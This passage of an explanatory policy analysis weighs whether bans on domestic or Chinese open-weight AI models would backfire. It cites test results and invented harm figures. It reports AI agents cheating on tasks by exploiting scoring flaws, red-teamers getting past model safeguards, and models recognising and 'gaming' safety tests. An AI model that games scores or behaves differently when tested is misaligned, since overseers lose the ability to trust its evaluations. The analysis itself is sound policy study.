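More recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Open-weight models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But two closed American models, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8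 Flash, cheated even more often, in 50.9 and 62.8 percent of runs respectively.

On this test, American and Chinese open-weight models seem to have a similar problem, and a closed model is not necessarily better. Customers who chose an open-weight model to save money might replace it with a cheap closed one, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their agents would then cheat more often, so c would be greater than d in the formula, and the ban would increase this particular risk even if nobody switched to a foreign model.

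Closed models resisted attacks much better than open-weight models in a public red-teaming contest that Gray Swan ran in November. Participants got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts, compared with 11.4 percent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest of the 24 models to break. Because Nvidia is American, this is evidence that some domestic open-weight models are easier to misuse than closed ones, but not that foreign open-weight models are worse than domestic ones.

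Tests like these are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, so a better score may not mean a safer model, as with Fable 5.2's audit. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models' ability to recognise tests had risen from near zero to almost the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

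Such tests would miss some of the dangers that worry American officials. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are. CNAS (2026) adds that widespread use could embed security vulnerabilities in other countries' systems and give the Chinese government leverage over the people who depend on them. These are reasons to think f is higher than the tests suggest, but they don't establish how much higher.

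For a determined attacker, a model's safety training matters less than its capabilities. The House committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. NIST identified that model as the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. Attackers can therefore already choose a Chinese model over a weaker American one. Banning the American model would raise the risk only from attackers who would otherwise have settled for the American model.

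Restrictions are therefore more likely to backfire through ordinary customers who switch to a model that makes worse mistakes or contains hidden flaws. The evidence that Chinese and American open-weight models differ is also weakest for these mistakes and flaws.

### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, concerns programs that let AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers originally made these programs for red-teaming. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to combining these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

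The finding is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that banning the release of these models would have prevented the attacks. The resellers give attackers illegal access to models without a download, and Martin's account doesn't include the share of attacks that relied on each source. Attackers could also keep using models they had already downloaded.

The finding suggests that a ban by one country would be easy to get around, but it doesn't show that a ban would backfire, since Britain had no ban for attackers to respond to. Anyone who loses access to an American open-weight model can use a Chinese one. The House committee cites public reports that the person who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

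The NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The programs are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. Against these attacks at least, better security would protect people whichever model the attacker had downloaded.

### The case for limiting release

A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. When the Commerce Department intervened in June, Anthropic could cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept running their copies. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at certain points in the supply chain, because developers lose control when they publish.

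Limiting a model's release could be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking skills. By September, Zhipu's open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to an American developer whom the House committee cites. The organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview therefore had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a similar model.

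The delay from a domestic ban depends on when foreign companies would release comparable models. If an American company would release a model with a dangerous ability in March, and a Chinese company would release an equally capable one in October, an American ban would delay public access by seven months. The ban would cause no delay if the Chinese company released its model in February instead.

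Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure cited in congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). But most models at that frontier are closed, so the estimate shows how much time the public would lose or gain if the leading American labs began publishing their weights, which they mostly choose not to do. An American ban on open-weight models would probably provide little extra time today in hacking, where NIST ranked a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, first among open-weight models.

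A ban on domestic release might slow foreign developers too, if they build on American models. But the House committee believes that Chinese developers copied many of their models' abilities from American frontier models, using fake accounts to collect answers. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't stop this copying. Zhou describes recent technical measures by Anthropic that address it more directly by limiting what people can extract from its closed models.

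An agreement that covered both countries would avoid much of the displacement, because neither country's users could switch to the other's new releases. China's draft controls are not such an agreement. China presents them as routine management of its technology trade, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, and they would let most open-source releases continue.

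### The case for openness

Open-weight models let outside researchers examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it and test how easily its safeguards can be removed without the developer's permission. Ivanov's study of pretraining loss, for example, relied on open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a study.

A ban could lose some of that research, which would make it more likely to backfire. Suppose research on domestic open-weight models keeps the harm from every model 10 percent lower than it would otherwise be. In the earlier example, the average harm after the ban becomes:

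(1.5 + 1.5s) / 0.9

This exceeds 1.8 when s is above 8 percent, so the ban backfires if more than about one in twelve displaced users move to a foreign model, rather than one in five.

The loss of research might be much smaller in practice. Researchers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, and many findings about how one language model works also apply to others. A government could also exempt small models, or let researchers study dangerous ones on secure computers. This access would preserve most of the research only if the people granting it didn't exclude critics or demand control over what researchers published.

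Open-weight models also protect customers from suddenly losing a service. Companies that relied on Fable 5 in June had to replace it at short notice, while a company running an open-weight model could have carried on. Released weights cannot be recalled, which makes useful models more dependable even though it also prevents the withdrawal of dangerous ones. This matters for safety if a hospital or power company would otherwise have to adopt an untested replacement in a hurry.

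### Banning foreign models instead

Most of the American proposals would restrict Chinese models, which would move users in the opposite direction. In the example, a ban on foreign open-weight models would affect the 40 percent of use that does 3 units of harm. Those users could switch to a domestic model that does 1 unit or a closed one that does 0.5.

Evasion alone can't raise risk, so such a ban would backfire only if it made people use foreign models more dangerously. It would most likely do this by encouraging companies to hide which models they use. The House committee points out that a company can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A supplier that might lose a contract would have more reason to hide the model's origin, and its customers wouldn't know to check for flaws in the original model.

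Suppose concealed use does 4 units of harm instead of 3, a share x of the foreign models' users conceal them, and the others move to domestic models. Average harm is then:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × [4x + 1 × (1 − x)] = 1 + 1.2x

It exceeds 1.8 only if more than two thirds of them hide what they are using. Under the same invented figures, the ban is therefore much less likely to backfire than a ban on domestic models. The chairs' proposed bill of materials would make concealment harder, as long as someone checks the lists.

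If Chinese models are no more dangerous than American ones, however, banning them would bring little safety benefit to justify the costs. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, might pay more for the same work. The remaining arguments for a ban would concern dependence and espionage, which the tests of cheating and misuse don't measure.

A US ban on releasing open-weight models would take new American ones away from everyone, including customers in countries that don't share the US government's concerns about China. Many of those customers would probably choose a Chinese model instead. By contrast, a ban on using Chinese models in US government work would affect only federal agencies and their contractors, and attackers would ignore it.

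The House committees also examined whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). If companies use Chinese models because of price, a cheaper American model would reduce that use without a ban. In the example, average harm would fall from 1.8 to 1.6 if a quarter of the foreign models' users switched to domestic ones. Two senior House Republicans have urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

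That policy carries its own risk, because attackers can download a cheap American model as easily as businesses can and remove its safeguards. As long as Chinese models are at least as capable, the American one adds little to what attackers can already do. If it became the most capable open-weight model at hacking, attackers would also have a reason to switch to it.
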